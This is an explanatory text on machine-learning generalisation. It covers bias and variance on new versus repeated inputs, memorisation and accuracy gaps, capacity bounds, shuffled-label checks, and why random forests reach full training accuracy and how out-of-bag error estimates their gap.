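Curth argues that this change of setting explains much of the apparent conflict between classical statistics and modern machine learning. Statisticians worked out the usual account of the bias-variance trade-off largely for repeated inputs. In that account, a more complex model has less bias and more variance. To test it on new inputs, she simulated 100 training points with five features, a curved true relationship and noise with a standard deviation of 5. She then applied the nearest-neighbour method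 with different values of *k*.

On the training inputs, lowering *k* reduced bias and raised variance, as textbooks describe. On 100 new inputs, lowering *k* still raised variance, but bias was lowest at intermediate values of *k*. Between *k* = 1 and *k* = 10, raising *k*, which makes the model less complex, reduced both bias and variance, so there was no trade-off over that range.

The cause is the distance to the nearest neighbour, which can be large when only 100 points cover five dimensions. Suppose a mango's average taste score is ten times its softness. A new mango has a softness of 0.50, and its two nearest neighbours have softnesses of 0.40 and 0.62. Even without noise, copying the nearest neighbour's score gives 4.0 instead of the correct 5.0. Averaging the two neighbours' scores gives 5.1, because one is too low and the other too high. Curth calls the error from such differences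 between a point and its neighbours neighbour-matching bias.

Averaging also creates bias when the true relationship is curved. If taste peaks at a softness of 0.50, the neighbours on either side both taste worse than the new mango, so their average is too low. In Curth's simulations, the matching bias was much larger than this averaging bias, which is why using more neighbours helped at first.

When Curth set the noise to zero, intermediate values of *k* still predicted new inputs best. Without noise, the model with *k* = 1 has no error on the training data or on repeated inputs. It does have error on new inputs, so its gap is positive, and all of that error is bias because the labels contribute no variance. A large gap on new inputs therefore need not mean that a model has fitted noise, and cleaner labels won't necessarily reduce it.

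### Models that fit every training score

For repeated inputs, every interpolating model has the same expected gap. Its prediction for a training input is the old score, and the new score differs from it by two independent noise terms, so the gap is 2σ². For new inputs, interpolating models can differ greatly. Patil and colleagues derive the gap for interpolating models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training scores, with weights that depend only on the inputs:

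gap on new inputs = σ² × (1 + sum of squared weights) + bias²

The nearest-neighbour rule puts all its weight on a single training score, so its gap is 2σ² plus the squared bias. A model that reproduced every training score but spread its weight equally over ten scores for a new input would have a gap of 1.1σ² plus the squared bias. No model that reproduces every training score can have a gap below σ², the noise in the new score. Random forests average over many labels in this way for new inputs, as "How tree size, number of trees and randomness change the test score" explains.

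Curth shows the contrast with linear regression on 100 examples, where only the first 50 features matter and the noise variance σ² is 0.25. Once the model has 100 features, it fits the training scores exactly. From then on, its error on the training inputs with fresh scores stayed at 2σ², or 0.5, however many useless features she added. Its error on new inputs peaked near 100 features and then fell again. This second fall, known as double descent, cannot occur on repeated inputs.

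Patil and colleagues measure a model's complexity by the number of features an ordinary linear regression would need to have the same gap. By their formula, with 100 training examples and no bias, the nearest-neighbour rule counts as 58 features and the model that spreads its weight over ten scores as 41. Even an interpolating model that predicts new scores as well as any model can, with a gap of σ², counts as 38. Its complexity is substantial by this measure only because it fits the noise in its own training scores, which doesn't harm its predictions.

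Repeated inputs still matter in practice. Curth points out that they occur when analysts record inputs coarsely, so that different individuals have identical features. A hospital that records only age group, sex and smoking status will see many patients with the same combination. If a model has seen one outcome for a combination and reproduces it, the model carries all the noise in that outcome into its predictions for later patients with the same combination.

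### Accuracy

Efron also derived his result for classification. If a good mango is coded as 1 and a bad one as 0, the error for a label *y* and a prediction *ŷ* is *y* + *ŷ* − 2*yŷ*, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. The terms cancel as before, so the expected accuracy gap on repeated inputs is again twice the average covariance between each label and its own prediction.

For 0–1 labels the covariance has a simple form. If the probability that a mango of this kind gets the label "good" is π, then

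Cov(*y*, *ŷ*) = π(1 − π) × influence

where influence is how much the probability of predicting "good" rises when the mango's own label changes from bad to good. With 10 per cent of labels wrong, π is 0.9 or 0.1, so the gap is 2 × 0.09 = 18 points times the average influence. An interpolating model has an influence of 1 and a gap of 18 points. This is the figure found earlier for the nearest-neighbour rule with plenty of data.

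Now suppose the *k* nearest neighbours vote, and all have the same true class as the mango being classified. With *k* = 3, a training mango's own label decides the vote only if the other two labels differ, which happens 18 per cent of the time. The gap is 18 per cent of 18 points, or 3.2 points. With *k* = 5, the other four labels must split two against two, which happens 4.9 per cent of the time, and the gap is 0.9 points.

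The best achievable accuracy in this example is 90 per cent. The last two columns of the next table split each gap, as before, into how far training accuracy is above that level and how far test accuracy is below it. The last row adds a rule that labels every mango "good", in a market where 60 per cent of the labels are "good".

| Rule | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Training above best | Test below best |
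|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 100% | 82% | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| *k* = 3 | 91.0% | 87.8% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| *k* = 5 | 90.2% | 89.3% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Always "good" | 60% | 60% | 0 | −30 | 30 |

The rule that calls every mango good has the smallest gap but by far the worst test accuracy, because its training accuracy is as far below the best achievable as its test accuracy is. Whenever training accuracy is below the best achievable, test accuracy falls short of the best achievable by more than the gap.

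An interpolating model has no training error, so its gap equals its test error. Of two such models, the one with the smaller gap is more accurate on test data, by exactly the difference between the gaps. Comparing an interpolating model with one that does not interpolate is harder, because their gaps include different amounts of fitting to the training data that does not hurt test accuracy.

Efron used a logistic regression, a linear classifier that estimates a probability, to predict from the distance whether a professional American football player's field-goal attempts would succeed. Fitted to 100 kicks, the model misclassified 31 of them, and Efron estimated the expected gap at 1.2 percentage points. Fitted to a random 20 of those kicks, it misclassified 8, and the estimated gap was 6.6 points. The model has two fitted parameters, so each kick has little influence on its own prediction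 when there are 100 kicks but much more when there are 20. The record grouped the kicks into five distances, so future kicks would plausibly come from the same distances as the training kicks.

### Self-influence on new examples

The accuracy gap is also exactly linked to self-influence for new inputs, if one measures influence by leaving an example out. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of a training example as the probability that a model trained on all the data labels it correctly, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. Averaged over the examples, the first probability gives the expected training accuracy. The second gives, on average, the accuracy on new data, because a left-out example is equivalent to a new one. The expected average memorisation is therefore the expected gap, except that the test accuracy is that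 of a model trained on one fewer example, which seldom matters.

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) also expresses the expected gap as an average of self-influences, for neural networks and over the whole course of training.

A gap of 20 points thus means that the model gets about a fifth of its training examples right only because it was trained on their labels. Feldman argues that this memorisation can be necessary. Many data sets contain a long tail of rare types, such as an unusual bird photographed from an odd angle, and a training set may include only one example of each. The training data does not show whether a type will come up again or almost never will, and a model that does not memorise such examples gets the recurring types wrong.

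Feldman gives an illustration with 50,000 types, whose frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank, and 50,000 correctly labelled training examples in ten equally common classes. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their type. The best possible learner memorises them and has an error of about 15 per cent on new data, so its gap is about 15 points. A learner that does not fit these examples loses about 7 points of test accuracy. If it guesses among the ten classes for them, its training accuracy is about 85 per cent and its test accuracy about 78 per cent, so its gap is about half that of the best learner even though it does worse on new data.

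This illustration has no label noise, so the best achievable accuracy is 100 per cent and the whole 15-point gap counts as a shortfall in test accuracy. Yet no learner could have done better from those 50,000 examples. The shortfall is therefore an upper limit on what a better model could gain from the same data, and only more data could recover the part that a better model could not.

Feldman's model assumes that the label of a rare type cannot be guessed from other types, which overstates the difficulty of many real problems. He also cites evidence from differentially private training, which strictly limits how much any one example can affect the model and produces very small gaps but lower test accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, one network reached 82.7 per cent test accuracy with private training and 92.8 per cent without it. Private training usually also adds random noise, so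 restricted memorisation probably accounts for only part of the difference.

### Why bias and variance don't add up for accuracy

Reducing variance while keeping bias fixed always lowers expected squared error, but it can also lower accuracy. Domingos (2000), in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and Its Applications*, reports that bias and variance behave quite differently under zero-one loss, which counts each wrong label as 1 and each right one as 0. He defines the main prediction for an input as the label that models trained on different samples choose most often. Bias for that input is 1 if the main prediction differs from the best label and 0 if it agrees, and variance is the share of models that disagree with the main prediction.

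Suppose two mangoes are both good and there is no label noise. For the first, 70 per cent of possible training samples produce a model that predicts "good", so the main prediction is right, and the variance and expected error are both 30 per cent. For the second, only 30 per cent of samples produce such a model, so the main prediction is wrong. The variance is again 30 per cent, but the expected error is 70 per cent. Variance causes all the errors on the first mango and all the correct predictions on the second.

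If the shopper trained a model on each of many samples and took a majority vote, the variance would disappear. The error would fall from 30 per cent to zero on one mango and rise from 70 to 100 per cent on the other. Voting raises overall accuracy only if it gains more on the inputs where most models are right than it loses on the inputs where most are wrong.

Several researchers have proposed other definitions for zero-one loss. Domingos complains in a companion article, *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, that the earlier ones have only an intuitive relationship to the squared-error version. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, proves that squared distance is the only symmetric loss, apart from changes of variable, with a clean split into bias and variance, so no definition for zero-one loss can fully succeed. An accuracy gap of 9 points therefore doesn't translate into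 a definite amount of variance. An analyst can measure a classifier's instability directly by training it on several resamples and counting how often its predictions change.

### What capacity bounds guarantee

Learning theorists have also tried to put an upper limit on the gap in advance, using only the size of the training set and the capacity of the method. Their main tool is uniform convergence. A class of classifiers, such as all straight lines on the mango chart, converges uniformly if, with high probability, a large enough sample brings the training error of every classifier in the class close to its true error at the same time. The guarantee therefore holds for whichever classifier the algorithm picks. Sterkenburg and colleagues summarise it as "what you see is what you get".

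The standard measure of capacity for two classes is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis or VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines on the chart it is 3. The central theorem of the field is that a class converges uniformly, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. One common form of the bound, for a class of dimension *d* and *n* training examples, is that with 95 per cent probability

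gap ≤ √((*d* × (ln(2*n*/*d*) + 1) + ln 80) / *n*)

For a straight line and the shopper's 400 training mangoes, the limit on the gap is 25 points. With 40,000 mangoes, it is 3 points. For a class of dimension 400 and 400 mangoes, it is 131 points, which rules nothing out because the gap cannot exceed 100. The bounds are loose because they must hold for the worst possible distribution.

A tight bound limits only the gap between training and test accuracy. If the good mangoes occupy a strip in the middle of the chart, even the best straight line may classify them poorly, and a large sample then guarantees only that its training accuracy will be poor too. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the error of the best classifier in a class the class's approximation error, and judging it depends on knowledge of the problem.

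The bounds are too loose to be useful for methods that can fit any labels, such as the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained to fit random labels. If two labels are assigned at random with equal probability, a classifier that fits them all has a training accuracy of 100 per cent and a true accuracy of 50 per cent. A bound that holds for every classifier the method can produce, on any data, must therefore allow a gap of at least 50 points. The bound depends only on capacity and sample size, so it is just as loose when the labels are real and the method predicts well. Litman and Guo call the classical bounds vacuous at practical scale.

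Label noise leads to the same conclusion. An interpolating model's gap stays at or above the noise rate however much data it has, whereas a bound based on a finite VC dimension shrinks towards zero. No such bound can apply to a method that keeps interpolating noisy labels as the data set grows. Sterkenburg and colleagues infer that any bound for these models would be vacuous, but the argument rules out only guarantees that shrink to zero. With a noise rate of 1 per cent, a guarantee that the gap is at most 2 points would be very useful.

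By the theorem, a guarantee over all distributions requires a finite VC dimension, but a method with unlimited capacity can still predict well on a particular problem. Some bounds use information besides capacity, such as the margins by which a classifier gets its training examples right, and the noise argument doesn't obviously exclude those. These bounds come up again in "Boosting after the training error reaches zero".

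### Reading a gap

A gap is easier to interpret alongside the training accuracy. In the table below, "high" means close to 100 per cent and "low" means well below it.

| Training accuracy | Gap | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The model has fitted labels that it could not have predicted from the other examples. Its test accuracy may be close to the best achievable or far below it, depending on the noise rate. | Whether a less flexible version of the same method has higher held-out accuracy |
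| High | Small | Test accuracy is high too, so the noise rate must be low and little improvement is possible. | Duplicated records, leakage, or a rare class that accuracy hides |
| Low | Large | The training set is probably small for the number of fitted parameters, as with Efron's 20 kicks. If training accuracy is below the best achievable, the loss on new data exceeds the gap. | Whether more data or a simpler model helps, and whether the test data come from the same source |
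| Low | Small | The model is too simple, or the labels are very noisy. The gap is the same in both cases. | Whether a more flexible method raises held-out accuracy, which would point to bias |

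## Why random forests reach 100 per cent training accuracy

A random forest usually has a training accuracy of 100 per cent or very close to it, whether the labels are clean or noisy. The algorithm resamples the data in a way that leaves most of the trees training on any given example. Each of those trees reproduces the example's label, and together they form a majority.

### Each example's own vote

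A fully grown tree, one with no size limit, labels every example in its bootstrap sample correctly if no two inputs are identical. Common software grows trees this way by default, including the R package randomForest (Wyner, Olson and colleagues, 2015, *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers*) and the Python library scikit-learn (Arnould, Boyer and Scornet, 2022, *Is interpolation benign for random forest regression?*).

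Each of the *n* draws in a bootstrap sample misses a given mango with probability 1 − 1/*n*, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is about 0.368 unless *n* is very small. The mango is therefore in the sample with probability 0.632, and in a forest of 500 trees, about 316 train on it and 184 do not. The 316 all vote for its training label, whether that label is right or wrong. With two classes, a label needs more than 250 votes to win, so the other 184 trees cannot change the result.

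By chance, fewer than half of the trees may train on a particular mango. Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Randomization as Regularization*, calculate the probability of this from the binomial distribution. The table below applies their approach to the worst case, in which every tree that did not train on the mango votes against its label, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Trees | Chance that the forest gets a given training example wrong | Expected errors in 10,000 training examples |
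|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.7% | 870 |
| 100 | 0.4% | 37 |
| 200 | 0.007% | 0.7 |
| 500 | about 1 in a billion | 0.00001 |

Mentch and Zhou use this calculation to dispute Wyner and colleagues' description of forests as interpolating classifiers. With a fixed number of trees, the probability that a forest fits every example falls to zero as the training set grows. They add that software sets the number of trees regardless of the size of the data, and that one R package for combining bootstrapped trees uses only 25 by default. They are right by the strict definition, but this makes little difference to the gap, because training accuracy is an average over examples and the middle column does not depend on how many there are. The worst case is also rare, since most of the trees trained without a given example usually classify it correctly. With 500 trees and a million examples, the chance of even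 one training error is about 0.1 per cent.

The result also holds for more than two classes, since 63 per cent of the votes is a majority however many classes there are. It does not hold for forests that predict a number, because they average their trees' predictions instead of taking a vote. If the shopper scores a mango one point too high, the trees trained on that mango predict one point higher and the others do not change, so the forest's prediction rises by about 0.63 points. Arnould and colleagues therefore leave the bootstrap out of their theory of interpolating forests. When every tree trains on all the data, each tree fits every score exactly, and so does their average.

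A forest that predicts numbers can still have a very high training score on data with no pattern. The score here is R², the share of the variation in the target values that the predictions account for. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *To Bag is to Prune*, notes that when a forest is fitted to pure noise, its training R² is at least as high as the share of examples each tree trains on, although its R² on new data is zero. If the trees that did not train on an example predict the overall mean on average, as in his idealised forest, the remaining training error is 0.368 times the noise, and the training R² is 1 − 0.368², or 0.86.

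### Subsamples, leaves and depth

The same reasoning shows which settings lower training accuracy. Let *a* be the share of trees that trained on an example, and *q* the share of the other trees that agree with its label. With fully grown trees,

vote share for the example's own label = *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*

Suppose a good mango is mislabelled "bad", and only a tenth of the trees that did not train on it predict "bad". With bootstrap samples, the vote share for "bad" is 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.1 = 0.67, so the forest reproduces the mistake. If each tree instead trains on a random 30 per cent of the mangoes, the vote share is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the forest predicts "good". The last column of the next table gives the share of trees not trained on an example that must agree with its label for the forest to reproduce it.

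| Share of trees that trained on the example (*a*) | Vote share for a wrong label with *q* = 0.1 | Agreement needed from the other trees |
|---|---|---|
| 63.2% | 67% | none |
| 50% | 55% | any above zero |
| 40% | 46% | 17% |
| 30% | 37% | 29% |
| 10% | 19% | 44% |

When *a* is above one half, a large forest fits every label, so its training accuracy is 100 per cent whatever the data. Below one half, the forest fits only labels that enough of the other trees support. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong and the other trees nearly always favour the true class, a forest with *a* = 0.3 has a training accuracy of about 90 per cent. That is the best achievable accuracy, so the 10 points of the gap that came from fitting wrong labels disappear. The section "How tree size, number of trees and randomness change the test score" covers whether test accuracy also improves.

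An analyst can set *a* directly by drawing each tree's examples without replacement, which makes *a* the subsample size divided by *n*. With replacement, *m* draws give *a* ≈ 1 − e^(−*m*/*n*), which is below one half when *m* is less than about 0.69*n*. In experiments in *Impact of subsampling and pruning on random forests* (2016), forests that drew 0.63*n* examples without replacement predicted about as well as forests with ordinary bootstrap samples.

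Larger leaves lower training accuracy in a different way, by making a tree less likely to vote for the label of an example it trained on. Suppose every leaf holds three records, and the mislabelled mango shares its leaf only with correctly labelled ones. Its label can be the leaf's majority only if the bootstrap drew the mango at least twice, which happens in 26 per cent of trees. With leaves of five records, the bootstrap must draw it at least three times, which happens in 8 per cent. Trees that missed the mango but still vote "bad" add at most 3.7 per cent of all trees if *q* is no more than 0.1. The total vote share for "bad" is therefore at most about 30 per cent with leaves of three and 12 per cent with leaves of five, so the forest does not memorise the label in either case.

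A depth limit usually enlarges the leaves too. A tree with *d* levels of splits has at most 2ᵈ leaves, so with five levels the shopper's 400 training records fall into at most 32 leaves, an average of at least 12.5 records each. The effect on training accuracy depends on the data. If one rectangle on the chart contains all the good mangoes and no bad ones, a few splits isolate them, and a shallow tree has perfect training accuracy without memorising anything.

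*Comments on* (2016), a response to a review article about random forests, points out that the number of leaves in a tree is roughly the subsample size divided by the leaf size. Both settings therefore control tree size, but they affect training accuracy differently. If each subsample contains more than half the data and each leaf holds one record, the forest fits every training record, however few leaves the trees have.

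Published results agree with this account. *Smoking Gun or Circumstantial Evidence?* used forests to identify genetic variants that raise disease risk, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. With a leaf size of one, a forest had an AUC of 0.998 in training and 0.687 in testing. The paper calls this overfitting and says that requiring each leaf to hold at least 10 per cent of the data solved it. But leaves that large lower the training score by construction, so the smaller gap alone doesn't show that predictions improved.

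The simulations in *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* covered 192 combinations of data and settings, with minimum leaf sizes of 2 and 20. The median training AUC was at least 0.97 except when the model had 16 binary features and leaves of at least 20 examples, or when it had only four binary features. Four binary features allow only 16 combinations of values, so many of the 200 or 4,000 simulated patients had identical features but different outcomes, and no tree could separate them.

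### The shuffled-label check

For a default forest, the vote calculation shows in advance that training accuracy will be about 100 per cent on any labels. For other methods and settings an analyst can find out by experiment:

1. Leave the training inputs as they are and shuffle the labels among them at random. This keeps the share of each class but removes any relationship between inputs and labels.
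2. Train the same method on the shuffled data with the same settings.
3. Record its training accuracy, and repeat with a few more shuffles.

Suppose 60 per cent of the shopper's training mangoes are good. A method that cannot memorise will get about 60 per cent of the shuffled labels right by calling every mango good. If a forest with large leaves has a training accuracy of 66 per cent on shuffled labels and 89 per cent on the real ones, most of the 29-point gap between 89 and 60 reflects a real pattern. A default forest scores 100 per cent on both, so its training accuracy would be the same even if colour and softness had nothing to do with quality.

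The shuffled-label check tends to exaggerate how much a forest memorises on real data. With shuffled labels and two equally common classes, about half the trees that missed an example vote for its label, so *q* is near 0.5. If *a* = 0.3, the label's vote share is about 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, and the forest fits most of the shuffled labels. The same forest did not fit the wrong label on a mango surrounded by correctly labelled ones, because *q* was 0.1 there and the vote share was only 0.37. A more realistic check is to flip a random tenth of the real labels and count how many of the flipped ones the trained model reproduces.

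The best-known use of the check is the neural network experiment described earlier, from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, with the same training settings for true and random labels. The table gives the results without the usual techniques for restraining a network, such as weight decay, which penalises large weights.

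| Network | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

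Training accuracy was almost the same whether test accuracy was 86, 50 or 10 per cent. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a network reached 95.2 per cent training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised varying proportions of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, while test error rose steadily towards the 90 per cent expected from guessing. The outcome can depend on the settings, though, since AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay on.

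Before Zhang and colleagues, *Prediction of Protein–Protein Interaction Sites in Sequences and 3D Structures* had already refitted forests of 200 trees on random labels, to judge whether the AUC on the real labels was better than chance. This is the older use of randomisation in statistics, which tests whether the data contain any signal. Zhang and colleagues looked instead at the training score, and so at what the method can memorise.

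If training reached only a small, simple subset of the models a network can represent, the capacity bounds of the previous section would apply to that subset and explain the small gaps on real data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the random-label experiment also rules this out, because a procedure confined to such a subset could not have fitted random labels. Many theorists now suggest that training favours simple models among the many that fit perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this kind of simplicity is a property of a single model, not of a class of models, and that no theorem links it to a small gap.

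A network that can memorise shuffled labels has not necessarily memorised the real ones. *The Randomness of Input Data Spaces is an A Priori Predictor* (2021) cites a finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks learn differently on real data than on randomised data. It proposes measuring how random the labels look along a random path through the inputs, and predicts that networks will do worse on new data when the label sequence is more random.

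### Out-of-bag accuracy

A random forest's training score is nearly always close to perfect, so the forest has to be judged by some other score. *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* compares forests with logistic regression on three medical data sets, using a measure that extends AUC to several outcomes. A perfect model scores 1 on this measure, and guessing scores 1 divided by the number of outcomes.

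| Data | Forest, training | Forest, test | Logistic regression, training | Logistic regression, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian tumours, five types | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Head injury, three outcomes | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Stroke, four types | 0.89 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The forest's training score is far higher on all three data sets, but on new patients it beats logistic regression only for the tumours.

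Out-of-bag accuracy tests each training example using only the trees whose bootstrap samples missed it. It is the share of examples for which the majority vote of those trees matches the label. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 are out of bag for the mislabelled mango. The full forest reproduces the wrong label with 334 votes out of 500, but the out-of-bag trees vote 166 to 18 for "good", which counts as an error, just as it would for a new mango with a wrong label.

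In the notation above, an example's out-of-bag vote share is *q* and its training vote share is *a* + (1 − *a*)*q*. A default forest classifies every training example correctly, so the gap between its training and test accuracy is approximately the share of examples for which *q* is below one half. An analyst can therefore estimate the gap without a test set, as 100 per cent minus the out-of-bag accuracy.

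The out-of-bag estimate works because a bootstrap sample that misses one mango is the same as a random sample of *n* draws from the other *n* − 1. The trees that missed it form a forest trained without it. *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests* (2022) notes that, with many trees, the out-of-bag error is almost equal to the error from leave-one-out cross-validation, which would require *n* separate forests. Unlike Efron and Tibshirani's bootstrap error, the out-of-bag error needs no correction for sample size, because the trees in the finished forest also train on bootstrap samples.

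Ten-fold cross-validation requires training ten forests, while out-of-bag error needs only one, trained on all the data. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) reports that out-of-bag estimates are often as precise as those from cross-validation, or more so. It also notes that they require bootstrap samples, and that a forest may predict slightly better without them.

A random forest can score much higher on its training data than out of bag. In *Identifying Predictors of Inpatient Verbal Aggression in a Forensic Psychiatric Setting*, a forest had an AUC of 0.94 on its training data and 0.60 out of bag, and the rest of the analysis used the out-of-bag predictions.

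Out-of-bag accuracy is noisier than the accuracy of the full forest and usually a little lower, because only about 37 trees in a forest of 100 vote on each example. In *Storms Prediction* (Ruiz-Gazen and Villa, 2008), the out-of-bag error of a forest that classified storm clouds settled after about 300 trees.

The out-of-bag score can also be too pessimistic when the training set is small and the classes are equally common. With ten good and ten bad mangoes, the trees that missed a particular good mango drew their samples from nine good ones and ten bad ones, so on average they lean slightly towards "bad", the wrong answer. Janitza and Hornung (2018) measured this bias in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, using 1,000 trees per forest. With 20 examples and 1,000 features unrelated to the labels, the out-of-bag error was 10 to 30 points above the true error of 50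 per cent, depending on how many features each split considered. On six real gene-expression data sets, with 20 or 30 training examples, it was about 5 points too high. The bias almost vanished with 1,000 examples, and it was small throughout when one class was much more common than the other.

Ordinary ten-fold cross-validation had the same bias, so its agreement with the out-of-bag error does not show that either is unbiased. Drawing each tree's subsample with the same class proportions as the full data removed most of the bias. The bias hardly affected the choice of how many features to consider at each split, although Janitza and Hornung warn that this may not hold for all data.

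Errors in the other direction are more dangerous because they make a forest look better than it is. If the training set contains duplicate rows, a tree's sample can leave out one copy and include another. The heart disease file has 1,025 rows for 302 patients. If a patient has three identical rows, a tree trained without one of them has an 86 per cent chance (1 − 0.368²) of having trained on at least one of the other two, so the out-of-bag vote almost always reproduces the label. The remedy, as with folds, is to keep each patient's rows together, here by drawing whole patients for each tree.

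Anything computed from the labels before the forest draws its samples has a similar effect. *Out of (the) bag* examines how encoding categorical features affects out-of-bag samples. If an analyst replaces each hospital's name with the share of its patients who died, calculated over the whole training set, each patient's outcome helps determine that patient's own features, even for trees whose samples leave the patient out.

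## How tree size, number of trees and randomness change the test score

A default forest predicts nearly every training label correctly, because most of its trees were trained on any given example. Adding trees or making the splits more random therefore hardly changes its training accuracy, so changes in the gap come almost entirely from changes in test accuracy.

### Why averaging helps on new inputs

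Suppose the shopper grows many trees on all 400 training mangoes, without bootstrap samples, to predict taste scores. Each tree keeps splitting until every mango has its own leaf, so every tree predicts the training scores exactly, and so does their average. Each tree places a new mango in the leaf of one training mango and predicts that mango's score. The training mango differs from tree to tree because random choices of features put the boundaries in different places. If ten trees use the scores of ten different training mangoes, the noise in their average has a tenth of the variance of the noise in a single score.

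Trees grown on the same data often copy the same mangoes, so the real benefit is smaller. Let σ² now stand for the variance of one tree's prediction for a new input, over possible training sets and random choices in growing the tree. Let ρ be the correlation between two trees' predictions. The variance of an average of *B* trees adds up *B* terms of σ² and *B*(*B* − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by *B*². That simplifies to

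variance of the forest = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*B*

In *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, Liu and Mazumder (2024) quote this textbook formula and point out that the first term dominates once there are many trees. With σ² = 4, ρ = 0.3 and 100 trees, the variance is 1.2 + 0.028 = 1.228, and adding more trees can reduce only the 0.028.

Going below 1.2 requires trees that are less alike, which is why a forest considers only a few random features at each split. This can make each tree less reliable and still improve the average. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical case where it raises σ² to 4.4 and lowers ρ to 0.2.

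| Trees | Variance with σ² = 4, ρ = 0.3 | Variance with σ² = 4.4, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 1.23 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 1.21 | 0.89 |

When trees vote on a label instead, combining them helps only on inputs that most trees get right, as in the example of the two mangoes.

### Local fitting around wrong labels

Wyner and colleagues describe the resulting classifier as "spiked-smooth". It fits each wrong training label only in a very small region (the spike), and averaging smooths its predictions everywhere else. They first consider points that lie on a straight line except for one, which is far off it. That point shifts a least-squares line along its whole length, but a curve that passes through every point is wrong only near the bad one.

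Interpolating classifiers differ greatly in how much of the input space a wrong training label affects. In one of their examples, 20 training points lie on a square grid of 400 cells, with no two in the same row or column. The best rule gives every point the same label, but a quarter of all labels are wrong, including five in the training set. A classifier that changes its prediction only in the five cells with wrong labels differs from the best rule on 1.25 per cent of the square. A classifier that can use only the horizontal coordinate has to change its prediction in five whole columns, or 25 per cent of the square. Both have a training accuracy of 100 per cent, but their test accuracies would be 74.4 and 62.5 per cent, which gives gaps of 25.6 and 37.5 points.

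Wyner and colleagues then ran real algorithms on 400 points spread evenly over a square, 80 of them with the wrong label. The best rule again predicts one label everywhere and is right 80 per cent of the time. They measured the share of the square on which each classifier agreed with this rule. A classifier that agrees on a share *s* has a test accuracy of 0.8*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). If each classifier fits all its training labels, this gives the following gaps.

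| Classifier | Square matching the best rule | Test accuracy | Gap (points) | Training above best | Test below best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One nearest neighbour | 79% | 67.4% | 32.6 | 20 | 12.6 |
| AdaBoost, 100 rounds | 87% | 72.2% | 27.8 | 20 | 7.8 |
| Random forest, 500 trees | 94% | 76.4% | 23.6 | 20 | 3.6 |

The noise rate accounts for all but 3.6 points of the forest's gap. Plots of six individual trees show how the forest keeps the remainder small. Each tree predicts the wrong label in several regions, mostly thin strips extending from the mislabelled points. The strips are in different places in different trees, so a vote of just these six already shrinks them. In a larger version, with 5,000 points in 20 dimensions, a forest agreed with the best rule on all but one of 10,000 new points, so its gap would be almost exactly the 20 points of noise.

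These simulations have no pattern to learn, so no rule could do better than one that ignored the inputs. A second example does have a pattern, with one majority label inside a circle and another outside it. It has 1,000 training points and a noise rate of 10 per cent. The forest and AdaBoost both had test errors of about 13 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a pruned tree and 20 per cent for the nearest-neighbour rule. Pruning removes the splits that seem to fit noise, but it also left the tree with too few splits to trace the circle. The forest's error was about 3 points above the noise rate, and the nearest-neighbour rule's was 10 points above it.

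Wyner and colleagues also flipped 5 per cent of the training labels in five real data sets and measured the average rise in test error over 50 random splits.

| Data set | Random forest (points) | One nearest neighbour (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Haberman (surgery survival) | 0.52 | 1.55 |
| Breast cancer | 0.39 | 2.29 |
| Voting records | 0.30 | 2.71 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 0.45 | 1.75 |
| German credit | 0.68 | 0.68 |

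On four of the five, the forest lost much less than the nearest-neighbour rule. The test labels were unchanged, so an interpolating forest's gap also grows by only these fractions of a point. If the test labels had the same errors as the training labels, its gap would grow by several points more.

### Effective parameters on training and test inputs

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2024), in *Why do Random Forests Work?*, measure this smoothing directly. When a tree predicts a number, its prediction is a weighted average of training labels. In a leaf with five examples, each has a weight of 1/5 and every other example has a weight of zero. A forest's weights are the averages of its trees' weights. For *n* training examples and any chosen set of inputs, they define

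effective parameters = *n* × average sum of squared weights

The *k*-nearest-neighbour method has *n*/*k* effective parameters, so dividing *n* by a model's effective parameters gives its effective number of neighbours. A fully grown tree copies one label for each prediction, so with 500 training examples it has 500 effective parameters. Averaging ten such trees that copy ten different labels gives each label a weight of 0.1, so the average has 500 × 10 × 0.1² = 50 effective parameters.

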